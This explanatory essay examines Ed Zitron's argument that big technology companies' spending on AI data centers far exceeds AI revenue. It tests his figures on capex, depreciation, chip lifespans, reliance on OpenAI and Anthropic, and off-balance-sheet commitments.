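# Ed Zitron's critique of big technology companies' spending on AI data centers

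## Ed Zitron's argument and the accounting terms behind it

Since 2023 the largest technology companies have spent heavily on data centers full of specialized chips, many of them designed by Nvidia, that train AI models and run them for users. The four leading builders are Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google) and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram). The first three rent computing power to other businesses through their cloud services, while Meta builds mainly for its own products. Companies that run data centers at this scale are called hyperscalers. Ed Zitron, a British technology writer, is one of the most widely read critics of their spending. He argues that AI does not earn enough to justify the spending and will not in the future. He thinks the companies will eventually have to cut back and that the damage will reach well beyond their own industry.

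Zitron writes a newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, and hosts a podcast, Better Offline. His day job is running EZPR, a small public relations firm, according to the WIRED profile *The Many Sides of Ed Zitron* (Craggs, 2026). Most of the firm's clients are technology companies, and some work in AI (Longreads, 2025). In *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble* (July 2025), Zitron says that he holds no stocks and no short positions (bets that a share price will fall), so he would not profit directly from a crash. He does, however, sell subscriptions at $70 a year to readers who want more on the subject.

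### From the "Rot Economy" to the "Rot-Bomb"

Zitron's argument grew out of his 2023 essay *The Rot Economy*, which barely mentions AI. In it, he complained that investors reward growth and hardly care whether a business is any good. Meta was one of his examples. Investors sold its shares while it was spending heavily on the metaverse, a planned virtual world, then bought them again after it laid off 11,000 people, even though the metaverse division had lost $13.7 billion. Zitron later applied the idea to AI, arguing that companies that have run out of fast-growing products will spend on whatever looks like the next one.

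In the July 2025 guide, Zitron calculated that by the end of that year Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tesla would have spent more than $560 billion in two years to bring in about $35 billion from AI. That autumn, he wrote in *Big Tech Needs $2 Trillion In AI Revenue By 2030* that the big companies must add $2 trillion in AI revenue within four years, or the money was wasted. He repeated the claim in 2026 in *The AI Industry Is Losing*.

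By then AI revenue had grown considerably, and Zitron's emphasis shifted from how little there was to who was paying it. *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0* (2026) attributed at least 89% of all AI revenue to two labs, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *The AI Demand Bubble* (August 2026) made the same point using analysts' estimates for Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The latest version of his argument, *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* (December 1, 2026), counted the trillions of dollars that the companies have committed to pay under leases and long contracts, much of which does not appear on their balance sheets.

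### Six terms and one invented data center

Much of the dispute is about which figures to compare. Suppose a company spends $100 billion this year on a data center that it expects to use for five years. A customer signs a contract to pay $150 billion over those five years. In the first year the customer pays $30 billion, with monthly payments rising evenly from $1 billion in January to $4 billion in December. Electricity, staff and repairs cost the company $5 billion a year.

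| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure (capex) | Money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment | $100 billion, all in the year of building |
| Depreciation | The yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life | $20 billion a year for five years |
| Gross margin | The share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers | $30 billion less $5 billion less $20 billion leaves $5 billion, or 17% |
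| Free cash flow | Cash from operations minus capex | Minus $100 billion in the building year, then plus $25 billion in the first year of use |
| Run rate, or annualized revenue | Revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year | $48 billion in December, in a year that brought in $30 billion |
| Backlog, or remaining performance obligations | Contracted future revenue that the company has not yet earned | $150 billion on signing, $120 billion after the first year |

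Zitron often compares one year's AI revenue with one year's capex. That comparison is a fair measure of how fast cash is leaving, but it cannot show by itself that the investment loses money. A project with $100 billion of capex and $30 billion of first-year revenue looks hopeless on this measure, but it makes money if it takes in $150 billion over five years against $125 billion of costs. Zitron responds that the spending never stops, and argues that AI bets cannot pay off while the companies put three or more times their AI revenue into new capex every year. This is true of cash, but whether each data center earns back its cost is a separate question that depends heavily on how long the chips last.

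If the chips in the example need replacing after three years, depreciation rises to about $33 billion a year and the 17% margin becomes a loss. Zitron relies on this point, arguing that chips wear out physically and that Nvidia releases a better one every year.

He also distrusts run rates, because customers can cancel and a good month may not be repeated. This objection is strongest for businesses with high customer turnover. If a business is growing quickly and keeping its customers, its run rate overstates the past year's revenue and may well understate the next year's.

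### The four premises

Put in order, the case has four premises:

1. The spending is vast and rising.
2. AI revenue is small beside it.
3. Most of that revenue comes from two labs that lose money.
4. Neither better products nor lower costs will close the gap.

The conclusion is that the companies buying the chips will eventually cut back.

Premise 1 is the easiest to establish. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta spent about $148 billion on capex in 2023 and $228 billion in 2024, and Zitron expected more than $400 billion for 2025, for a three-year total of about $776 billion. These figures cover all capex, including Amazon's warehouses, and Zitron says only that "much of it" went to AI. Even so, spending is clearly rising, and Amazon alone planned $220 billion for 2026.

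The $2 trillion in AI sales that the test requires would repay the $776 billion if 39 cents of every dollar were left after running costs. That margin is plausible for a cloud business. Reaching $2 trillion in sales is harder, and every further year of building increases the sales needed.

Premise 2 has less data behind it because the companies publish so little. Zitron relies on analysts' estimates, press leaks and inferences from what companies don't disclose. He told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in a podcast interview that no public company making a lot of money from something has ever wanted to hide it (Bateman and Zitron (2025), in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*). That reasoning has already failed once. Microsoft announced an AI run rate of $13 billion in January 2025 and then stopped updating the figure, which Zitron took as a likely sign that it was flat.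 When Microsoft next gave a number, in 2026, it was $37 billion. Even so, Zitron wrote in 2026 that the whole industry's revenue for the year, including cloud rentals, had barely reached $100 billion, which is small compared with the capex.

Premise 3 matters because OpenAI and Anthropic pay their computing bills partly with investors' money, and some of those investors are the hyperscalers. This is a form of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. If the labs failed, the hyperscalers would lose that revenue but still have the data centers.

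Premise 4 concerns both products and costs. On products, Zitron complains that language models are unreliable. A model produces a probable answer, so it will sometimes be wrong without any sign that it is, and he thinks no amount of extra software can fix that. He told IT Brew, in *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, that the models could do basically what they could a year earlier, though he allowed that they might be better at coding. Coding is a large exception, since it is the use businesses most visibly pay for, and it is no longer the only one. Dan Luu, a software engineer, points to rapid gains in mathematics, science and video as well as code in his hostile review, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). He also notes that Zitron conceded limited improvement in mid-2026.

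Zitron's critics usually reply that inference, the work of running a trained model to answer users, keeps getting cheaper. He answers that only the price has fallen. Labs charge less per token (a fragment of text, the unit in which they sell), and he thinks investors are subsidizing the cuts. He is right that a lower price doesn't prove that the labs' costs have fallen. But the evidence he cites, the labs' large and growing computing bills, is also inconclusive, because total bills can rise with heavier use even if each token costs less to process.

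### How much depends on the technology

Bateman asked Zitron whether believing in a bubble requires believing that the technology is bad, or whether this could be an investment mania around something sound. Zitron said that large language models are not a bad idea on their face and might be fine if they did not cost five to ten times their revenue. When Bateman described using ChatGPT to work out whether to file taxes jointly with his wife, Zitron called it the next generation of search, but said that nothing of the kind could make the finances worthwhile and that the financial side "just overrides any hope there is."

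So a reader can accept premises 1 to 3 while finding AI useful every day. But premise 4, and with it the financial argument, depends on a technical forecast that models will not get much better. If models become much more valuable, customers may pay much more for them, and a gap between spending and revenue in 2025 would be a normal result of building early. Zitron made that forecast in the same interview, saying that the models were no longer getting better and that what people saw then was pretty much what they would always get.

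When asked what would change his mind, Zitron first said that he did not know, then said it would take running a model for some tiny fraction of a cent per query. For people who doubt that there is a bubble, he compared the more than half a trillion dollars already spent with perhaps $60 billion or $70 billion of revenue, and predicted that costs would keep rising along with sales. Neither he nor Bateman set a revenue threshold that would change his mind, although the $2 trillion test from a few weeks earlier could have served as one.

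### Why a cutback would spread

Zitron expects the cut to start when growth slows at one of the big companies and its managers look for losses to reduce. In July 2025, five customers (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Tesla) supplied about 42% of Nvidia's revenue, according to figures he took from Yahoo Finance. Those five, together with Apple and Nvidia, made up around 35% of the value of the US stock market. He worries that if one large buyer orders fewer chips, or merely hints that it will, Nvidia's growth will slow and investors who paid for that growth will sell. They would then start to doubt the other six companies' AI stories, and ordinary people's retirement funds would lose money.

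Zitron sums this up by claiming that a handful of companies buying chips supports 35% of the market, which is too strong. Meta makes its money from advertising and Apple mostly from phones, and a company that stops buying chips keeps the cash. The direct exposure is Nvidia's own value, about 7% of the market on his figures. The rest of the fall would have to come from a change in investor sentiment, as he acknowledges. A precedent is the sharp drop in Nvidia's shares in January 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek drew attention to cheaper ways of building models. Zitron thinks investors were frightened that Nvidia might not sell more chips every quarter forever. By the same logic, cheaper custom chips could help the hyperscalers and still hurt the market.

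Zitron has become more pessimistic about the wider damage. In November 2025 he told Bateman that the hyperscalers would survive and that small shareholders would suffer most. He did not expect anything as bad as 2008, because he saw no sign of banks and insurers running out of money. By August 2026 he thought that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars in data center loans would go unpaid, causing losses for banks and for private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system.

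In December, citing the Federal Reserve's November report on financial stability, Zitron put the large AI companies' off-balance-sheet arrangements at more than $3 trillion. About $1 trillion of that is leases that have not yet begun. The other $2 trillion or so is guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses the goods. He then added $895 billion of commitments by Anthropic and $718 billion by OpenAI, for a total above $4.6 trillion. This total can count the same money twice, once as a lab's commitment to a cloud company and again as the cloud company's commitment to a landlord or chip supplier, because OpenAI's $718 billion is backlog for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, or money they expect to receive. The danger he describes does not depend on the larger number, since if a lab defaulted, the cloud companies would lose the income and still owe their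 own suppliers.

However, Zitron himself says that the labs' computing bills now account for so much of the growth in cloud revenue that the hyperscalers may see continued building as necessary for their survival. That gives them a reason to keep building long after an outsider would have stopped, which makes it very hard to predict when they will stop.

Zitron's main texts give no date for the collapse, and both the July 2025 guide and the autumn piece say that he does not know when it will come. *AI Bubble 2027* (August 2025) instead gives conditions for it, including slower growth at Nvidia, the failure of a major lab and a hyperscaler publicly ending its building program, and warns that the unwinding could take a year or more. But when asked on stage in Seattle in 2025 when the bubble would burst, he answered, "No later than Q3 2026," according to GeekWire. Microsoft's capex rose to a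 little over $45 billion in that quarter, from $41 billion in the quarter before.

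## The 2025 count of AI spending against AI revenue

Zitron's July 2025 guide supports premises 1 and 2 by comparing planned 2025 capex with estimated AI revenue that year for each of the four hyperscalers.

| Company | 2025 capex | 2025 AI revenue | Basis of the revenue figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80 billion | $13 billion | Run rate that the company announced in January 2025 |
| Amazon | $105 billion | $5 billion | An analyst's estimate |
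| Google | $75 billion | $7.7 billion | A Bank of America analyst's estimate |
| Meta | $72 billion | $2–3 billion | A company forecast disclosed in a court case |
| Total | $332 billion | $28.7 billion | Uses $3 billion for Meta |

On these figures, the companies would take in about 9 cents of AI revenue for every dollar of capex.

Zitron says five companies, including Tesla, had $560 billion of capital expenditure over two years against $35 billion of AI revenue, but the spending total seems to leave out Tesla. By his figures, the other four spent $228.4 billion in 2024, and adding the $332 billion for 2025 makes $560 billion. The revenue total is less exact. His 2025 entries plus his 2024 figures for Microsoft and Amazon come to $36 billion, and he gives no 2024 figure for Google or Meta. These problems don't much change the gap between spending and revenue.

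### Checking the revenue figures

Microsoft (2025) announced an AI run rate of $13 billion, up 175% in a year, with its results for the last quarter of 2024. Zitron used that figure as Microsoft's AI revenue for all of 2025, which assumes that a business that had almost tripled would stop growing. Since the run rate had reached $37 billion by 2026, revenue for 2025 was probably closer to $20 billion.

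His figure of $4.7 billion for Microsoft in 2024 also looks low. Growth of 175% to $13 billion implies a run rate of about $4.7 billion at the start of that year, so full-year revenue should have been higher.

In the same passage, Zitron says that OpenAI, which rents Microsoft's computers at a steep discount, accounted for $12.7 billion of Microsoft's AI revenue over 2024 and 2025. His own entries for those years, $2 billion and $10 billion, sum to $12 billion, a small discrepancy. His claim that Microsoft's "real" AI revenue is only $3 billion has a more serious problem. He gets that figure by subtracting what OpenAI was expected to spend during 2025 from a run rate that Microsoft reached before the year started.

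Other analysts gave higher estimates for Amazon. John Blackledge of the investment bank TD Cowen expected Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, to bring in $7.1 billion of generative AI revenue in 2025, according to TipRanks' *Amazon (AMZN) Hitting the Right Notes as GenAI Revenues Set to Surge*. Another TipRanks article puts his 2024 estimate at about $2.8 billion, almost the same as Zitron's $2.77 billion. In early 2025, Amazon said only that its AI revenue had a run rate of several billion dollars and was growing by triple-digit percentages, as CRN Asia's *Amazon CEO* reported. A year later the run rate was above $15 billion, so $5 billion was probably too low.

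The Google figure is a misreading. Zitron quotes a news report about a forecast by Justin Post of Bank of America. Post expected $4.2 billion of AI subscription revenue in 2025, made up of $3.1 billion from AI plans sold through Google One (a consumer storage service) and $1.1 billion from AI features in Workspace (Google's office software). The $7.7 billion was his forecast for Workspace as a whole. He also expected Workspace price increases to bring in a little over $1 billion a year, which fits the $1.1 billion figure for AI features.

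But the $4.2 billion covers only subscriptions. Google also rents AI infrastructure to businesses that pay by use, and its cloud chief, Thomas Kurian, has said that it has made billions from AI, according to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud CEO Says Tech Giant Has 'Made Billions' on AI*. So Zitron's $7.7 billion may be close to the true figure by coincidence.

Meta's figure comes from *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by writers who object to Meta training its models on their books. The writers' unsealed briefs quote an internal Meta forecast from June 2024 that generative AI would drive "more than $2 billion" of revenue in 2025, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025). The forecast was a year old when Zitron used it.

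The capex figures also went out of date. Google raised its 2025 plan to between $91 billion and $93 billion, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini surges past 650 million users as AI race heats up*, and by the autumn Zitron expected the four companies to spend more than $400 billion. A rough update might use revenue of $20 billion for Microsoft and $7.1 billion for Amazon, and keep the existing revenue figures for Google and Meta. That gives about $38 billion of revenue on $400 billion of capex, or between 9 and 10 cents per dollar, so the errors in the revenue and capex figures nearly cancel out.

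### What the count leaves out

A harder question is whether these two columns belong next to each other at all.

Not all of the capex is for AI, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the "vast majority" of its spending was on AI for AWS, according to Kinney's *Amazon planning $100 billion AI infrastructure spend in 2025*. The $105 billion is Amazon's capex in the last quarter of 2024, $26.3 billion, multiplied by four. Even if only half of the four companies' capex was for AI, it would still be almost six times the AI revenue in Zitron's count.

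AI can also bring in money that companies don't label as AI revenue. On its July 2025 earnings call, Alphabet (2025) told investors that AI was "positively impacting every part of the business" and that search revenue had grown by a double-digit percentage. Amazon said its shopping assistant, Rufus, was on pace to produce an extra $10 billion in sales, according to *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* (Smith, 2025). That is twice Zitron's figure for Amazon's AI revenue, though a dollar of retail sales is worth much less to Amazon than a dollar of cloud revenue because most of the retail dollar pays for the goods.

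Zitron calls claims like these hand-waving unless the companies publish the amounts. He has a point about Alphabet, since search was growing long before it had AI summaries, and some of the AI spending may only protect revenue that Google already had. But leaving the benefit out treats it as zero, which is also a guess. The problem is worst for Meta, which earns 99% of its revenue from advertising and uses AI chips to choose which ads to show. A count of $2–3 billion therefore misses most of what those chips are for. Even so, dropping Meta from the table raises the ratio only to about 10 cents per dollar.

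The most important objection is that the equipment lasts for several years. Spread over six years, the $332 billion comes to about $55 billion a year. Over four years, it comes to $83 billion a year. Subtracting the $28.7 billion in revenue leaves a 2025 loss of between $27 billion and $54 billion, instead of a gap of $303 billion, before counting electricity, staff or repairs.

Combining the objections can close the gap. If half the capex was for AI and all of it lasts six years, the yearly cost is just under $28 billion. Revenue covers that but leaves almost nothing for running costs. Half also looks too low, at least for Amazon, given Jassy's "vast majority".

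Jassy wrote in his 2026 letter to shareholders that Amazon pays for land, power and chips 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for them. Most of the equipment bought in 2025 therefore had little chance to earn anything that year. This is a good defense of the 2025 figures, but it also means that older equipment earned most of the $28.7 billion, so the $332 billion needs to bring in new revenue on top of that.

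### How long AI chips stay useful

The companies used to depreciate servers over three or four years and now do so over five or six, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, thinks they lengthened these periods to make their profits look higher. Fortune (2025) reported his estimate that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that this would inflate Oracle's profits by 26.9%.

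The companies also disagree about how long their equipment will last. In early 2025 Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. In the same reporting season, Meta raised its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years.

Cooper, who writes about accounting for investors, doesn't think this shows manipulation. Under accounting rules, a company depreciates an asset over the time it expects to use it, so two companies with different plans for the same chip can use different periods. A company that sells its chips after three years should also subtract the expected resale price before working out depreciation, which narrows the difference in depreciation. A company that overestimates how long it will use its equipment has to take the loss later. Amazon, for example, recorded about $920 million of accelerated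 depreciation and related charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

That last argument is weaker than the others. Managers may care more about this year's profits than about a charge several years away, and Cooper concedes that companies often leave such losses out of the adjusted profits they show investors.

Cooper is more worried about the rules themselves. International standards require companies to depreciate the major parts of an asset separately, but US standards do not. If half the cost of a $100 million installation is in parts that last five years and half is in parts that last fifteen, depreciating them separately produces a charge of $13.3 million a year for the first five years. Using a single ten-year life produces a charge of only $10 million a year. A company can therefore follow the US rules honestly and still overstate its early profits.

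The evidence on whether the chips physically wear out goes against Zitron. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips nine years after their launch and that Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the main type of AI chip.) The often-cited 9% yearly failure rate comes from a Meta training run with 16,384 chips, but Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions to the job, many of which a restart can fix. At a research cluster called Delta, staff replaced six cards out of more than a thousand, a yearly rate of 0.36% for Nvidia's A100 and 0.82% for the newer H100. The H100 figure is based on only 146 days of use.

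But a chip that works may not earn much. Zeoli thinks chips make most of their money early, while the companies charge the same depreciation every year. If depreciation on the $332 billion fell in equal steps over six years, the first year's charge would be $95 billion instead of $55 billion, and the last year's would be $16 billion.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has answered Burry by saying that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, replies in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (2026) that the fact that old chips still run does not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earned enough. A rival with newer chips may do the same work for much less. Prices for used chips would be a helpful check, but few are sold, and shortages distort what buyers pay.

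The dispute over chip life matters little for the 2025 count. Spread over three years, the life that pessimists favor, the $332 billion costs $111 billion a year. Spread over nine years, the age at which Google retired the P100, it costs $37 billion a year, which is still more than the $28.7 billion in revenue. Chip life matters far more for whether later revenue can catch up, since companies have more time to earn back their spending if a chip still earns well in its sixth year than if it lasts only three.

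### The comparison with Amazon Web Services

People who disagree with Zitron often tell him that AWS lost money for years too. Amazon makes a similar argument in Jassy's letter, where he describes heavy spending followed by strong cash flow in "the first big AWS growth wave" and predicts the same for AI. He adds that AWS had a run rate of $58 million three years after its launch, while its AI business passed $15 billion three years into the AI boom, nearly 260 times as much.

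Zitron answers that AWS was cheap. He takes Amazon's capex for 2014, $4.9 billion, and adjusts it for inflation to $6.76 billion. He assumes that AWS cost that much every year for ten years, for a total of $67.6 billion, which is less than Amazon's capex for 2024 alone.

This estimate is deliberately high. The 2014 figure covers the whole company, including warehouses, and Amazon had spent only $3.4 billion the year before. Zitron says the true cost of AWS was probably much lower, which would help his case. He mistakenly writes that the ten-year total is less than one-fifteenth of Amazon's planned $105 billion capex for 2025. It is about 64% of that amount, and only the single year's $6.76 billion is less than one-fifteenth.

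AWS was certainly cheaper, but a bigger investment can be sound if the business is also bigger. Zitron also stops counting AWS's spending in 2015, when it became profitable, but cites its 2024 revenue of more than $100 billion, which took another decade of building. Jassy's comparison has the opposite fault, because he boasts about the revenue and leaves out how much more Amazon is spending to get it. Neither compares spending with revenue at the same stage, which is what a reader would need.

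Zitron also argues that AWS met a demand that already existed. When it launched, companies were already running websites and applications, usually at high cost and with specialist staff. Amazon had built infrastructure for its own store and could offer them something better. Zitron thinks generative AI is more like a feature of the cloud than a new kind of infrastructure, and that technology companies built data centers before customers had a reason to use them.

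This was not obvious in 2006. A *Bloomberg* article from that year, which Zitron quotes, included an analyst's view that Amazon's new businesses would bring no economic return "for the foreseeable future," and 11 of the 27 analysts covering the company rated it underperform or sell. Zitron fairly replies that they were not worried about AWS's running costs. But they were worried about demand, and they were wrong. Jassy now says that AWS cannot meet all the demand for its computing power, and that customers have already committed to a substantial portion of what it is building in 2026. One of those commitments, for more than $100 billion, is from OpenAI, so that part of the demand depends on how much OpenAI can pay.

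The history of AWS also weakens Zitron's argument that no public company hides a business that makes a lot of money. In 2015 Katy Huberty, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, had to estimate AWS's results from Amazon's overall accounts and concluded that AWS was losing money. That same year Amazon revealed that it was profitable.

### How much revenue would be enough

Zitron's test of $2 trillion in new AI revenue within four years comes from an autumn 2025 newsletter. The free part stops before the derivation, so only subscribers can check it. In a rough reconstruction, the $776 billion of capex from 2023 to 2025, spread over six years, costs $129 billion a year. A 10% return on the full amount adds $78 billion a year, which brings the total to about $830 billion over four years. The remaining $1.2 trillion or so would have to cover running costs and future building.

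A few weeks earlier, the consulting firm Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI's scaling trend* (2025) had used the same number for the revenue the whole industry would need each year by 2030. Zitron's wording suggests a total over four years, or an average of $500 billion a year, so Bain's target is much harder to meet. Bain estimated that the industry would fall $800 billion a year short, even after counting the money businesses could save by using AI.

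Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) puts spending on new data centers at $500 billion a year and the yearly revenue needed to fund it at $2 trillion. That implies $4 of yearly revenue for each dollar spent on building.

JPMorgan's estimate is far lower than Bain's. The bank calculated that AI needs $650 billion of revenue a year to give a 10% return on the investment expected through 2030, according to OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. That is equivalent to an extra $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. The estimates differ partly because JPMorgan calculated the revenue needed to give investors a modest return, while Bain's figure is what it would take to pay for building at that pace.

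These estimates date quickly because the spending keeps growing. By June 2026, JPMorgan expected the hyperscalers' capex to reach $650 billion that year and more than $1.1 trillion in 2027 (Fortune, 2026). At Bain's ratio, $1.1 trillion of capex would require $4.4 trillion of revenue a year, although JPMorgan's figure includes some spending unrelated to AI.

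## Dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic

As AI revenue grew in 2026, Zitron still called it pathetic, but his case came to depend on premise 3, that most of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which cannot pay without investors' cash. Growth doesn't refute this argument the way it can refute the claim that there is little AI revenue. If OpenAI's computing bill doubles, Microsoft's AI revenue rises and so does its dependence on OpenAI. The argument does require that the labs supply most of the revenue, which the evidence largely supports, and that they cannot pay from their own sales, which fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic.

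### The two labs' share of AI revenue

In May 2026 Zitron estimated that OpenAI supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue and that Anthropic supplied about 80% of Amazon's. Microsoft and Amazon had disclosed only their total AI revenue run rates, which were $37 billion and more than $15 billion respectively. He based the percentages on leaked billing figures and some guesswork.

For Amazon, Zitron started from Anthropic's spending on AWS, which was $518.9 million in one month of 2025, a rate of $6.2 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue had more than quadrupled since then, so he guessed that its AWS bill had doubled to about $12 billion a year, which is 80% of $15 billion.

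Zitron's estimate of OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue in the first quarter of 2025 probably uses a figure from the wrong quarter. He got 71% by dividing the $2.947 billion that OpenAI spent on inference at Azure, Microsoft's cloud, by the roughly $4.14 billion he calculated for Microsoft's AI revenue. The $2.947 billion seems to be from the second quarter, because his leaked figures of $2.075 billion, $2.947 billion and $3.648 billion add up to $8.67 billion, the total he had earlier reported for the first nine months of 2025. The first-quarter figure should therefore be $2.075 billion, and the share 50%. This covers only inference, so OpenAI's full share would have been higher.

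Firmer evidence came from Microsoft's annual filing, which showed that the company took in $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. Using Bloomberg's figure of about $34 billion for Microsoft's total AI revenue, Zitron puts OpenAI's share at 71%. His conclusion was right despite an error in one of the steps. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that the $24.1 billion includes payments under a revenue-sharing deal, so not all of it is for computing. At the end of the fiscal year, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, or about three months of bills at that year's average rate.

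Zitron also made the revenue look smaller than it was. In May he wrote that Amazon's AI run rate was 0.419% of its capex so far and that Microsoft's was about 1.04%, but he had divided one month's revenue by more than three years of spending. A full year's revenue at the same rate is 5% of capex for Amazon ($15 billion on $298 billion) and 12.6% for Microsoft ($37 billion on $294 billion).

By his own figures, Microsoft's position has improved considerably since the July 2025 guide.

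| Microsoft | July 2025 guide | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $13 billion | $34 billion |
| From OpenAI | $10 billion | $24.1 billion |
| Capex | $80 billion | $115 billion |
| AI revenue as a share of capex | 16% | 30% |
| The same without OpenAI | Under 4% | About 9% |

The comparison is rough, given the problems with the July 2025 figures, but AI revenue grew much faster than capex, with or without OpenAI.

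By August, Zitron had analysts' estimates for all three cloud companies. Barclays expected the two labs to supply 73% of Amazon's AI revenue in 2026, with $14.1 billion from Anthropic and $9 billion from OpenAI out of $31.6 billion. Anthropic's share alone would be 45%, far below Zitron's figure of 80%, although his figure covered only the first quarter. UBS put the two labs' combined share at 59%. Wells Fargo estimated 70% or more for Microsoft.

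Zitron guessed that the labs' share at Google was at least 75%, but the UBS figures he cites imply about 56%. In those figures, the labs spend $35.6 billion on Google's computers in 2026, while Vertex, the platform through which Google sells access to AI models, brings in $28.3 billion.

Zitron would count much of Vertex as lab revenue too, because many of its customers use it for Anthropic's models. That makes sense for estimating what Google would lose if Anthropic disappeared, but it weakens the claim that the money comes from investors. A bank that uses Claude pays from its own budget, whether it buys through Vertex or directly from Anthropic. Having two large customers is a risk for the cloud companies, but it doesn't show that few people want AI, because the labs are buying computing power to serve their own customers.

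Revenue from a few large customers can also repay an investment. A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the OpenAI relationship had cost the company more than $100 billion, including $13 billion invested in OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI between July and September, about 11% of Microsoft's total. At that rate, Microsoft would take in $100 billion from OpenAI in two and a half years, before running costs, if OpenAI can keep paying.

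### Circular financing

Zitron thinks the labs can pay only because their suppliers help them. In the spring of 2026, Google invested $10 billion in Anthropic and agreed to put in up to $30 billion more. Anthropic plans to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years. In one deal he describes, Google sells its AI chips, known as TPUs, to Anthropic, installs them in a data center it built, and charges Anthropic to use them there. Private lenders supply $35 billion for the purchase, with a guarantee from Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google.

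Amazon put $5 billion into Anthropic within a week of Google's investment, and $50 billion into OpenAI over the year. That $55 billion is more than twice what Barclays expected the two labs to spend on AWS in 2026. Zitron concludes that Amazon and Google are paying themselves and recording the money as revenue.

The usual defense of these deals is that suppliers have always financed their customers. Suppose a truck maker lends a delivery company the price of a truck. The truck maker has made a real sale if shops pay the delivery company enough to cover the loan. Otherwise, it has only funded its own sale. By this test, Amazon's and Google's deals are ordinary supplier finance if the people and businesses that use Claude and ChatGPT pay enough to cover the labs' bills.

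Anthropic now earns more than it spends on computing, whereas in the last quarter of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent. Its share prospectus, known as an S-1, became public in October 2026. In the second quarter of that year, Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of computing costs, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Over the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used. It also had 11,900 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 the previous September. Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So most of the money that Amazon and Google invested has not come back to them as cloud revenue.

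OpenAI's revenue does not cover its costs. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, and Microsoft took in the same amount from OpenAI in those three months. That left roughly nothing to pay Amazon, Google, Oracle or OpenAI's own staff, so investors had to cover those costs.

Even a sound deal of this kind adds risk, because if the lab fails, its supplier loses both a customer and the value of its stake. The Federal Reserve raised this concern in its November 2026 Financial Stability Report. According to Fan Zhijing's (2026) summary in Yicai's *美联储重磅报告*, the Fed found that chip designers and hyperscalers often guarantee the debts of smaller companies in which they own shares, and that a downturn could hurt the guarantors far more than their balance sheets indicate.

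### The $4.6 trillion of commitments

More than $3 trillion of Zitron's December total of $4.6 trillion in obligations comes from the same Fed report. The rest is OpenAI's and Anthropic's own commitments.

*The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the Fed's count covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The count includes residual value guarantees, in which a company promises to make up the difference if equipment is worth less than an agreed amount, even though the companies may never have to pay. It also includes payments due years from now without discounting them to today's value. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, called the total a "potential maximum nominal value," and the Fed cautions that it is "not directly comparable" with debt.

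Zitron notes that only about $435 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments cannot be cancelled. Tully found $630 billion in seven contracts, of which 70%, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. Their figures for firm commitments are close, but they differ on what else to count. The total is growing quickly. In September, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) put Anthropic's computing commitments at $518 billion.

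The OpenAI figure is less certain. In May, Zitron said OpenAI and Anthropic together had committed to spend $718 billion with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. In December, he gave the same figure for OpenAI alone, with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. If the May description was correct, he counted some of Anthropic's contracts twice in his total.

Adding the labs' commitments to the Fed's count could also count the same chips twice, as in the Broadcom deal. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, published by an investment site, describes about $31 billion of senior debt (the part that gets repaid first) and $4.5 billion of junior debt, with Broadcom guaranteeing the chips' residual value for the senior lenders. Anthropic's payments for those chips would be part of its commitments, and Broadcom's guarantee would be part of a count like the Fed's, so up to $31 billion of chips could add $62 billion to Zitron's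 total.

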